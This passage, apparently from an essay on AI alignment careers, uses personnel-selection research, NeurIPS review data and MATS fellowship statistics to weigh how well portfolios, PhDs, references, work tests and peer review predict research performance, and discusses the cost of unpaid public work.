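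A correlation of 0.3 can be very useful to an employer who rejects most applicants. Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. Someone who scores z standard deviations above the applicants' average can be expected to perform r × z standard deviations above average. The top 10% of scorers are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the average score, so an employer who hires them can expect performance about 1.75 × r standard deviations above that of the average applicant, or about 0.5 when r is 0.3.

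With a correlation of 0.42, this gain is 0.74 standard deviations, and about 79% of the people hired will be better than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.07, the gain is only 0.12 and the share is 55%, hardly better than picking names from a hat. Being choosier helps too. A programme that takes 5.5% of applicants, as MATS did for summer 2026, gains about 2.02 × r. (All of this assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it.)

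### What psychologists have measured

For more than 20 years, people mostly compared hiring methods using estimates that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) and concluded that many were much too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new figures.

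| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Lowest tenth of settings fall below | Gain from hiring the top 10% (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
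| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions about the job and scores the answers on a fixed scale. Psychologists call a work test a "work sample".

The fourth column matters because these methods work much better in some places than in others. Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the structured interview's validity as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. An employer who wants to avoid a bad result might prefer the work sample, which has a lower average but a slightly better worst case.

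The figure for ability tests may still be too high. The studies behind it are at least 50 years old and come largely from manufacturing. A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century found a lower figure, 0.23, possibly because jobs now involve more teamwork.

Hiring methods that resemble the job tend to predict job performance better than tests of general qualities such as intelligence or personality. This is encouraging for public work, since a research project is a lot like a research job. But work samples and knowledge tests only suit people who can already do some of the work, so an employer that relies on them will miss people it could have trained.

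Years of experience predict job performance better among beginners than among experienced workers. One review found a correlation of 0.49 in groups that averaged less than three years in the job, and 0.15 in groups that averaged more than 12. A self-taught candidate's first few months of practice may therefore matter more than a senior engineer's tenth year.

### Why the estimates fell

The old and new estimates differ mostly because of one statistical correction. An employer only sees the performance of people it hired, who usually had similar, high scores. When scores vary less, their correlation with performance shrinks. Psychologists call this range restriction and correct for it by estimating what the correlation would have been among all applicants.

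The right correction depends on how the employer chose the people in the study. In a predictive study, applicants take the test and researchers follow those who get the job. If the employer hired the top half on that test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants. Correcting for this raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to about 0.40.

In a concurrent study, current employees take a test that had no part in hiring them. If they were hired through an interview that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the spread of their scores is still at least 90% of the spread among applicants, unless the employer was extremely selective. Correcting for the reduced spread then raises the same 0.25 to about 0.28 at most.

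About 80% of the studies were concurrent, but earlier reviews applied the large correction suited to predictive studies to all of them. Sackett and colleagues made a correction only where they had a sound basis for one.

Oh, Le and Roth dispute the new figures. They argue that range restriction can also matter in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer and chose them by a measure that correlated above 0.70 with the test. They think few of the studies met both conditions. Other critics object that leaving out a correction is also a judgement, and that most of the new estimates are uncorrected for range restriction. If the critics are partly right, the true values are somewhere between the two columns. The dispute matters most for ability tests, because structured interviews and work samples are near the top of both columns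 and years of experience are at the bottom of both.

Alignment employers are so selective that they would run into range restriction if they studied their own staff. If a work test has a true correlation of 0.33 with performance and an employer hires the top 5.5%, the correlation among the people it hired would be only about 0.13. With 30 hires, the employer would find a negative correlation about a quarter of the time, and might drop a good test.

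### The closest studied relatives of a portfolio

Nobody seems to have measured how well a research portfolio predicts job performance. The nearest equivalent is the accomplishment record, which the psychologist Leaetta Hough introduced in 1984 in a study of attorneys. Scores correlated with the attorneys' job performance but not with their grades or aptitude tests, so the method measured something that grades and tests had missed. It also showed smaller differences between ethnic groups and between men and women.

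OPM's *Accomplishment Records* describes the procedure. The employer chooses four to eight abilities that matter in the job. For each one, applicants describe the accomplishment that best demonstrates it, including the problem, what they did and how it turned out. They usually name someone who can confirm the account. The accomplishment can come from volunteer work or a hobby, which suits self-taught people. A panel of trained raters then compares each description with written examples of low, medium and high ability.

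The behavioural consistency method is nearly the same, but covers only the five to ten behaviours that separate an employer's best staff from the rest. McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter (1988) combined 15 studies of 1,148 people and estimated its validity at 0.45, higher than any of the revised figures in the table.

That estimate is probably too high. Two of the same psychologists had earlier analyzed ten studies and found a raw correlation of 0.24, which corrections doubled to 0.49. Sackett and colleagues don't include the method in their revised list. A rough alternative is to correct the 0.24 only for the unreliability of supervisors' performance ratings. With the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues generally use for such ratings, this gives about 0.31, close to the correlation for work samples.

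The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Evaluating Job Applicants* (2014), a report on hiring for government jobs, treats samples of past work as a variant of the accomplishment record. It lists two drawbacks, which apply equally to portfolios: the employer can't be sure who produced the work, and samples from different people are hard to compare. In alignment hiring, one applicant might send a replication of an interpretability paper and another an essay on deceptive models.

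Clicking through a candidate's links is therefore a long way from the method that psychologists tested. The candidate decides what to show, the reader has no written examples to compare it with, and usually nobody confirms who did what. It is more like reading a CV and forming a general impression. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board gives CVs a validity of 0.11, and warns that readers give more credit to detailed ones even when the detail is irrelevant. (The 0.11 comes from the 1998 review, where it applies to a system that awards points for training and experience, so even this isn't a measurement of casual reading.)

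Readers can also agree with each other and still be poor judges. Ash (1984) found that people who rated applications by general impression agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but their ratings correlated only 0.36 with behavioural consistency scores.

An employer could adopt the useful parts of behavioural consistency forms and accomplishment records in fairly little time. It could ask each applicant for one project and short answers to the same four questions: what they wanted to find out, which decisions they made themselves, what they found, and who can confirm this. Two reviewers could then score the answers against examples from past applicants. In the published studies, scoring a behavioural consistency form took 2.5 to 12 minutes, which is realistic for a first screen. OPM estimates that developing an accomplishment record takes two to four weeks.

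Many applicants never return the forms, and some of them are probably good researchers who dislike writing about themselves. AI can also now write fluent answers, as it did with proposals on Freelancer.com, so confirmation from someone else matters more than it did in 1988. Candidates can put the four answers under each link on their CV without waiting for employers to adopt any of this.

### What a PhD adds

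A PhD usually takes three to six years and ends with a thesis that other researchers examine. It gives students practice at choosing questions, recovering from failed experiments and writing papers, with a supervisor to correct them. Nanda thinks his own career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get a PhD. But he attributes much of what works in academia to this apprenticeship, and when he began supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

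A PhD is evidence that a university admitted someone, that they stuck with a difficult project for years, and that examiners accepted the result. It is weaker evidence that they can write reliable code in a large shared codebase or that they know anything about alignment. Nanda warns that experienced researchers from other fields will have to relearn some of their instincts when they move into interpretability.

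Research suggests that degrees predict job performance poorly. Dye and Reck (1988) found an average correlation of 0.13 between level of education and performance, using data on 67,809 people. A smaller analysis the following year found a correlation of −0.04. Dye and Reck also found no evidence that graduates of more prestigious institutions did better work.

These figures mostly concern ordinary jobs and may understate the value of a PhD for research jobs. Employers who insist on a certain degree never hire people without it, so researchers can't compare the two groups. Nobody has compared alignment researchers with and without PhDs.

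Google DeepMind traditionally expected research scientists, but not research engineers, to have a PhD. Some current advertisements for research jobs, including Apollo's and the one for UK AISI's transparency team, are more open to candidates without one. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have no PhD. However, a requirement for long experience can be just as big a barrier for a self-taught candidate.

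PhD graduates normally have several papers, a supervisor who has watched them work for years, and co-authors who know people in the field. These may help them more than the degree itself. A self-taught candidate with one excellent project can match a graduate's best paper more easily than the graduate's whole publication record and contacts.

### What a reference is worth

Reference checks have a validity of 0.26, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, citing the 1998 estimates. Their validity probably varies a lot between referees. Nanda writes that the usual practice with references, especially in the US, is "to basically lie". Exaggeration varies from place to place, so he considers references mostly useless unless the employer understands the culture they come from or, ideally, trusts the referee.

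Suppose one candidate in five is strong. A generous referee praises all the strong ones and 80% of the others, so only 24% of the people they praise are strong. A strict referee praises 80% of the strong ones and 10% of the others, so 67% of the people they praise are strong. The two could write the same letter. If half of all referees are generous and half are strict, and an employer doesn't know which kind wrote the letter, praise raises the chance that the candidate is strong from 20% to only 33%.

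This helps explain why the employers that MATS interviewed relied so much on referees whose standards they already knew. Such referees also have a reason to be honest, because an employer who hires a bad researcher on a referee's recommendation will ignore that referee's next one. Someone who has written only one reference for that employer has less to lose.

A referee can also describe things that a finished project doesn't show, such as whether the candidate met deadlines, asked for help when stuck, or made colleagues' work harder. The referee can confirm who did what on a joint project, which is useful even if they are too generous about everything else.

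### What Nanda's ten-hour task found

Nanda, a MATS mentor, learned far more from a ten-hour work task than from CVs. He called the difference "like night and day", and he also turns down many people who look good on paper.

The direction of this finding fits the research, since work samples predict performance better than years of experience do, but its size is harder to judge. Nanda compared the task with CVs, which are weak predictors, and not with a careful reading of an applicant's best project. He sees how the people he accepts turn out, but not the ones he rejects, and he hasn't published a correlation. His impression could also be mistaken, since interviewers often feel they have learned a lot from unstructured conversations, which have an estimated validity of 0.19. Still, Nanda's task is a small piece of the research his fellows go on to do, so it may well predict performance better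 than an average work sample.

The main advantage of a work test over a portfolio is that everyone gets the same problem, so an employer doesn't have to work out whether a three-month replication is more impressive than a two-week original experiment. The time limit should also make the results more comparable, although some applicants will spend 30 hours on a ten-hour task without saying so. They can also get help from a friend, or use AI when the rules forbid it. A supervised test prevents most of this but is harder to arrange.

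A short test mostly shows how well people do when they try their hardest. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance and distinguish it from typical performance, which is how someone works over a long period. Their example is a 1980s US Army study in which trained observers watched soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio. Most soldiers would make an effort for the length of such a task. Similarly, plenty of people can concentrate for ten hours on a task that might change their career, but fewer will still be checking their results in the third month of a project nobody asked them to do.

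A finished project is therefore better evidence of persistence than a work test, though it's imperfect because candidates leave out the projects they abandoned.

Work tests take a lot of applicants' time. If 300 people each spend ten hours on a task, they spend 3,000 hours in total, and most get nothing for it except practice. The employer needs 100 hours to grade the results at 20 minutes each. A public project takes much longer, but the candidate can reuse it. If a project takes 250 hours and the candidate uses it in ten applications, that works out to 25 hours per application.

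### How much a conference acceptance shows

Peer review doesn't fully solve the problem of judging public work, because the experts who review a paper often disagree. NeurIPS has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would make the same decisions.

The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 and on 203 of 882, or 23%, in 2021. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%, so the real process was better than a lottery, but not hugely. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, even among those the other had chosen for a spotlight, an honour for the best submissions.

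An employer can still reasonably count an acceptance in a candidate's favour, but shouldn't hold a single rejection against them. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper that one had rejected. A paper with an even chance at each conference has about a one-in-eight chance of three rejections in a row, which could easily set its author back a year.

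Reviewers also judge a paper without knowing which author had the ideas, and they rarely rerun the experiments. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he has co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. He says that interpretability researchers care less about peer review than people in most academic fields do. A specialist may learn more from 20 minutes with a preprint than from the name of the conference that accepted it.

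### The alternatives side by side

The entries in this table are judgements, based partly on the studies above and partly on what employers and mentors report.

| Evidence | What it shows best | Cost to the candidate | Cost to the employer | How someone could fake it | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public portfolio | Choice of question, persistence, clear writing | Weeks or months, but reusable | Minutes to skim, hours to check | Let an AI agent or a co-author make the decisions | People whose best work is confidential |
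| PhD | Years of supervised research | Three to six years | Almost nothing | Rely heavily on a supervisor's ideas | People who changed career late |
| Reference from a known referee | Everyday working habits and who did what | Months of working with that person | A short call | Difficult, since the referee would have to lie too | People who have worked alone |
| Work test | Skill at a set task | Two to 20 hours for each employer | Writing the task and grading it | Exceed the time limit or get secret help | People who would need training first |
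| Peer-reviewed paper | Work that some experts found good enough | Months, plus the wait for reviews | Almost nothing | Take credit for a co-author's work | People who don't know academic conventions |

### How the evidence combines

Employers can usually use more than one kind of evidence. The benefit of combining two depends on how much they overlap. If two measures have correlations r₁ and r₂ with performance and c with each other, the validity of their best weighted combination is √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂c) ÷ (1 − c²)].

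A second measure is useful only if it adds information the first doesn't provide. If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42 and a work sample 0.33, their combined validity would be 0.53 if the two were uncorrelated and 0.47 if their correlation were 0.3. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be 0.42, no better than the interview alone.

This is also why the lower estimates for single methods matter less. Across every combination of up to five common methods, Sackett and colleagues found that average validity fell only from 0.51 with the old estimates to 0.47 with the new ones. With six methods it reached 0.61, and it was still 0.56 when they gave the ability test no weight.

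Nobody has measured how much a portfolio overlaps with degrees, references or work tests as evidence of ability. It probably overlaps a lot with a research work test, since both show whether someone can run a sensible experiment and explain it. A candidate who has already done very well on the test may gain little from a second or third project. A portfolio should overlap less with a known referee's opinion, because the referee can describe the candidate's working habits. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board makes a similar point about CVs, which it considers poor evidence alone but useful once a reference check has confirmed their contents.

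The order in which an employer uses the evidence also matters. Suppose an employer screens applicants first and lets a quarter of them take an excellent work test. If the screen has no validity, about 25% of the top tenth of applicants reach the test. With a validity of 0.11, about 31% do, and with 0.31, the rough estimate for a scored record of accomplishments, about 45% do. Even that screen rejects more than half of the top tenth, so an employer that can test more people should probably do so.

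To get anything like 0.31 from public work, though, the employer would have to score it properly.

When a candidate's portfolio and work test give different impressions, the employer has good reason to ask questions. A candidate with an impressive project and a poor test may have had a bad day, or someone else may have done the difficult parts of the project. Twenty minutes of detailed questions about the project should usually show which. A candidate with a dull portfolio and an excellent test is easier to assess, because they have just done the work under the same conditions as everyone else.

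## How often does public work lead to a job, and who can afford to produce it?

Public work has helped some people get alignment jobs, but nobody knows how often. Nobody seems to have tracked a group of people who posted alignment research and counted how many got jobs in the field.

### How some people got in

Employers sometimes contact a post's author directly, as they did with Hobbhahn. But besides blogging, he was doing a PhD in machine learning, had done independent research and took part in MATS, and employers still turned him down more than once in 2022. If no offer came, he planned to continue the same research on a grant or his own money. He eventually started Apollo Research, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS uses that quotation to advertise its fellowship.

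Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Research Debt*, is the best-known example of someone without a degree. He left university to help defend an acquaintance against criminal charges, began researching machine learning independently, and eventually got an internship at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. That was more than ten years ago, when far fewer people were competing for such places. His blog was also exceptionally popular, so his career is a poor guide to how much an ordinary good post helps someone get a job.

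Joseph Bloom's route is more recent and probably easier to copy. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom, who now works at UK AISI, maintained TransformerLens, a library researchers use to look inside language models, and wrote another library, SAE Lens. He also did a MATS fellowship with Nanda. An employer could therefore look at code that other researchers relied on and ask his former supervisor about him.

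80,000 Hours recently hired a developer called Luca, who had built a website that matches people with AI safety jobs. When 80,000 Hours began improving its own job board, a contact recommended talking to him. He still had to pass several stages of assessment before he got an offer. It helped that his project was almost the same as the job.

Other people got into the field mainly through contacts. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes volunteering at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, where someone later got in touch about a policy job because he knew the writer was available. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* is by someone who changed career late, became operations director at MATS in June 2025, and credits new relationships and persistence. Neither job was in research, where public work counts most.

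Candidates without contacts can write to strangers. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends emailing researchers about their papers and not taking it personally if they are too busy to answer. Many don't answer. In a reply to Marais, Pooja Manvikar, who was looking for a non-technical job, estimated the chance of hearing nothing at around 99%. If that rough impression is right, sending 50 emails gives about a 39% chance of getting at least one answer. If one person in ten answered, sending ten emails would give a 65% chance. A short question about the recipient's own paper, with a link to a replication of it, should get more answers than a request for an introduction.

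It also helps to write for someone who has already shown interest. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how its author met a senior Canadian official who was looking for safety research, emailed him summaries of it every couple of weeks, and posted adapted versions on a personal website. Many public posts never reach a reader with that much reason to care.

### How many people get a fellowship

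Fellowships are the only route with decent data. The most detailed figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another page of the unsigned MATS analysis.

| Stage of MATS selection, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or similar | 519 | 23.6% |
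| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 804 is higher than the roughly 600 given in *MATS fellow selection*, partly because some people reached mentors by special routes that didn't depend on their score. Nearly two-thirds of applicants still never reached a mentor, so a subtle and careful post wouldn't have helped them much unless an automated grader could detect its quality.

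Competition has grown quickly, from 878 completed applications for one cohort to 2,210 three rounds later, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance, four attempts would give a 21% chance of at least one offer. The attempts aren't independent, since the same weakness can lead to rejection all four times, but someone who publishes a good project between rounds should have a better chance the second time.

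In Nanda's stream, about eight of the 32 people in the online phase go on to the full programme. He hasn't said how many apply, so outsiders can't calculate what share of applicants get that far. Reaching only the online phase can still be useful. In one 2025 cohort, five people who went no further with Nanda found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten more write papers from their short projects. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, also interviews people from the online phase whom Nanda can't take (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*).

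There is some evidence that this kind of work shows ability that an application form misses. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the main MATS selection in 2026. Automated grading put 14 of them below the cut-off, yet eight of those 14 (57%) made a mentor's ranked list, compared with 19% of all the empirical research applicants who reached the mentors. Some of the eight may have been on the list of Nanda himself, who already knew their work. The sample is also tiny, and the 95% interval runs from 33% to 79%.

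### How many fellows get jobs

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Earlier in 2026, it reported 80% for alumni who had finished before 2025. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that jobs are getting scarcer. "Working in" the field could mean anything from a permanent job to a short grant.

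If 5.7% of MATS applicants get an offer and 75% of fellows end up in the field, roughly 4.3% of applicants, or one in 23, enter the field through the program in any one round. The share who reach the field by any route is higher, because some rejected applicants find another way in.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of its fellows joined the company. In an earlier advertisement, it said that over 40% had received a full-time offer, and Built In gives a range of 25% to 50% for offers. These figures can all be true, since some people turn offers down and cohorts differ. More than 200 people have now taken part, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship, so a fellowship is also one of the more reliable ways to produce public work.

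MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and asked what had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, not all answered this question. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The survey is less useful for measuring employment because alumni chose whether to respond, and those with good jobs were probably more likely to do so. The published results are also inconsistent. The table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50% to 80% or more.

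Jobs outside research can be even harder to get. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, puts MATS's hiring rate for operations roles at about 2%. Kidd thinks many of these roles don't need specialist safety skills, but they attract a lot of applicants.

### Does public work make the difference?

The MATS analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?* is the closest thing to a study of this question, though it covers fellowships and formal publications, not jobs and blog posts. It found that in the two most recent cohorts, an applicant's earlier publication record was the best single predictor of whether they published after being admitted. A prediction based on all the application scores ranked a fellow who published above one who didn't about three times in four. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the analyst built and tested the prediction on the same people, and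 one of the two cohorts had only 21 fellows.

Predicting who will do well during the fellowship is harder. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings, probably in part because only admitted applicants were rated and their scores varied less than those of the whole applicant pool.

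*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that counting the kinds of AI safety activity on an application, such as courses and programmes, was barely better than chance at identifying the applicants whom mentors ranked. It suggests asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed.

The only evidence of how often public work leads to a job is personal accounts, and these suffer from survivorship bias because most come from people who succeeded. Suppose 200 people each spend six months producing public work, and ten of them get jobs. Eight of those ten write about how they did it, but only four of the other 190 write about failing. Someone who reads all 12 accounts will see a success rate of two-thirds, when the true rate was 5%.

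People who already work in the field have the same problem. In another reply to Marais, a commenter called Denis points out that every applicant these people know from work got hired, so their encouragement is sincere but based on a 100% success rate. Fellowship websites make the problem worse by quoting the alumni who now run organisations.

The ten successful people might have got jobs without publishing anything. If 200 equally able people published nothing and seven of them got jobs, public work would account for only three of the ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, between 5% and 3.5%, a researcher would need about 2,800 people in each group. That is more than MATS's largest pool of applicants, which may be one reason nobody has done such a study. A cheaper study could compare people who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed, and see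 how many are in the field 18 months later. But it would measure the value of the fellowship, not of the posts that helped people get in.

### What it costs

In this invented example, 200 people did a total of 100 years of unpaid work for three extra jobs, or about 33 years per job. It illustrates how advice that is good for the person who gets the job can require a lot of unpaid work from the group that follows it as a whole.

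Time is the main constraint for most people. A 250-hour project takes about six weeks full time, but more than seven months for someone with a job and eight spare hours a week. By then, another team may have published the result.

Fellowships give some idea of what self-funded candidates go without. According to MATS's announcement on the EA Forum, each fellow in the winter 2027 cohort receives $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and, for technical work, up to $16,000 a month of computing. Someone who does a three-month project at home goes without the equivalent of $19,200 in stipend and also has to pay rent. After the fellowship, roughly 80% of fellows who apply for a funded extension get one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* calls the extension the perfect time to look for a job, because fellows don't have to take the first well-paid offer to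 cover their rent.

Computing is a smaller obstacle than those budgets suggest. *Five headlines that died* cost about $13 in computing, and many small interpretability projects cost little more. Training large models or running thousands of agents is expensive, so candidates who want to do either may have to choose a different question.

Candidates with good portfolios also need permission to work. Anthropic requires its fellows to have the right to work full time in the UK, the US or Canada, or to obtain it themselves, which is usually difficult without an employer's help. MATS covers the cost of a J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors, and sometimes lets exceptional people take part remotely. For two equally good candidates living in the same country, citizenship may therefore matter more than another project.

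Alignment researchers mostly publish in English, so people who write it as a second language need longer for each post. They can have a language model polish their drafts, but the resulting posts may need an AI label on LessWrong. *MATS fellow selection* reports that applicants whose text a detector rated as more AI-written also did worse, although MATS had no explicit rule against AI-written text. Nobody has checked whether this affected second-language writers more than others, but they have more reason to use language models.

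Contacts may be harder to get than any of these. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation made a mentor's ranked list, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. The reference itself can't explain the whole gap, because the 250 people who had one had often worked in the field already, while the others included many whom MATS rejected before they had given any references. Still, most self-taught candidates are in the second group. yeedrag applied with references from a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had co-written yeedrag's first-author paper, which was unrelated to safety. Even posting a preprint on arXiv now requires an endorsement from an established author.

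### Should the field select people who can wait?

By June 2026, Marais had spent six months treating paid web design as a side project while volunteering for two organisations, taking two careers calls and a course, attending a conference in London and redesigning a portfolio. This had led to some promising conversations but no paid contract. Marais worried that few people would get that far, and had heard rumours of organisations exploiting newcomers who need to work for free and feel they ought to make sacrifices for the cause.

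Several people who replied had similar stories. One had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six looking for an operations job. Karen Maria Alston, who was making a similar move, asked whether the system was selecting people who can withstand long periods of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because they had family obligations and needed to earn money.

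Marais thought this was a good point, but wondered whether some of the selection might be appropriate, because the field depends on a fairly small group of donors. This has some merit, since a small non-profit may not know whether it will have money in 18 months, and an employee who can't bear that uncertainty may leave at a bad time.

But how long someone can work unpaid depends on their savings as well as their temperament. A calm person with two children and a mortgage may have to give up after a month, while an anxious one with rich parents can continue for two years. This also weakens public work as a signal. In the earlier example, a project took a strong researcher 100 hours and a weak one 400. If the strong researcher gives up four times as much pay per hour, the project costs both of them the same. An employer who sees only finished projects will then miss some strong researchers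 who couldn't afford to do one.

In another reply, Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications, wrote that if better-qualified people are getting the jobs, the system is working. That may be true of any one job, but an employer can't know how good the people who dropped out would have been.

Mark Aiken suggested that organisations offer short paid projects, such as designing a set of interview exercises or reviewing legal templates. The organisation would get something useful, the newcomer would have work to show, and both would learn whether they suited each other. A month's paid contract is about as good a test of whether someone can cope with uncertainty as six months of volunteering, and many more people could afford to take it. These projects would need supervision, though, and experienced staff are already short of time.

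### When the best work is confidential

Employers, rather than a lack of money, prevent some strong candidates from publishing. Someone who has spent six years detecting fraud at a bank may have nothing on GitHub but still be excellent at catching misbehaviour in AI systems.

An empty portfolio usually counts against an applicant, but it is no evidence of their ability either way if their contract barred them from publishing. Reviewers can only allow for this if they know about it, so the candidate should explain the restriction in a sentence near the top of the CV.

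They can then describe the work in general terms that their employer is happy with, and name someone who can confirm it. For example:

> I ran the models that decide which card payments to block. Before each release I tested the new model against the old one on the same week's payments. I cancelled two releases because the improvement came from a labelling error. My former manager can confirm this.

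This shows that the candidate uses baselines and will give up a result they wanted, without revealing how the bank catches fraud. An interviewer can ask how the candidate noticed the labelling error, and the candidate can explain the reasoning with made-up data. yeedrag's situation was similar but simpler, because the manager at the insurance company could vouch for yeedrag's research there on finding weaknesses in AI systems.

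The candidate usually still needs to show that they understand alignment, and a small public project can do that. The fraud specialist could spend two weeks testing a published method for catching misbehaving AI agents and report how many false alarms it raises. They should read their contract first, because some employers own code that staff write in the evenings. If they can't do even a small public project, they can focus on employers such as METR, which judges researchers mainly on work tests, or apply for jobs like OpenAI's misalignment role, where internal work counts towards a research record.
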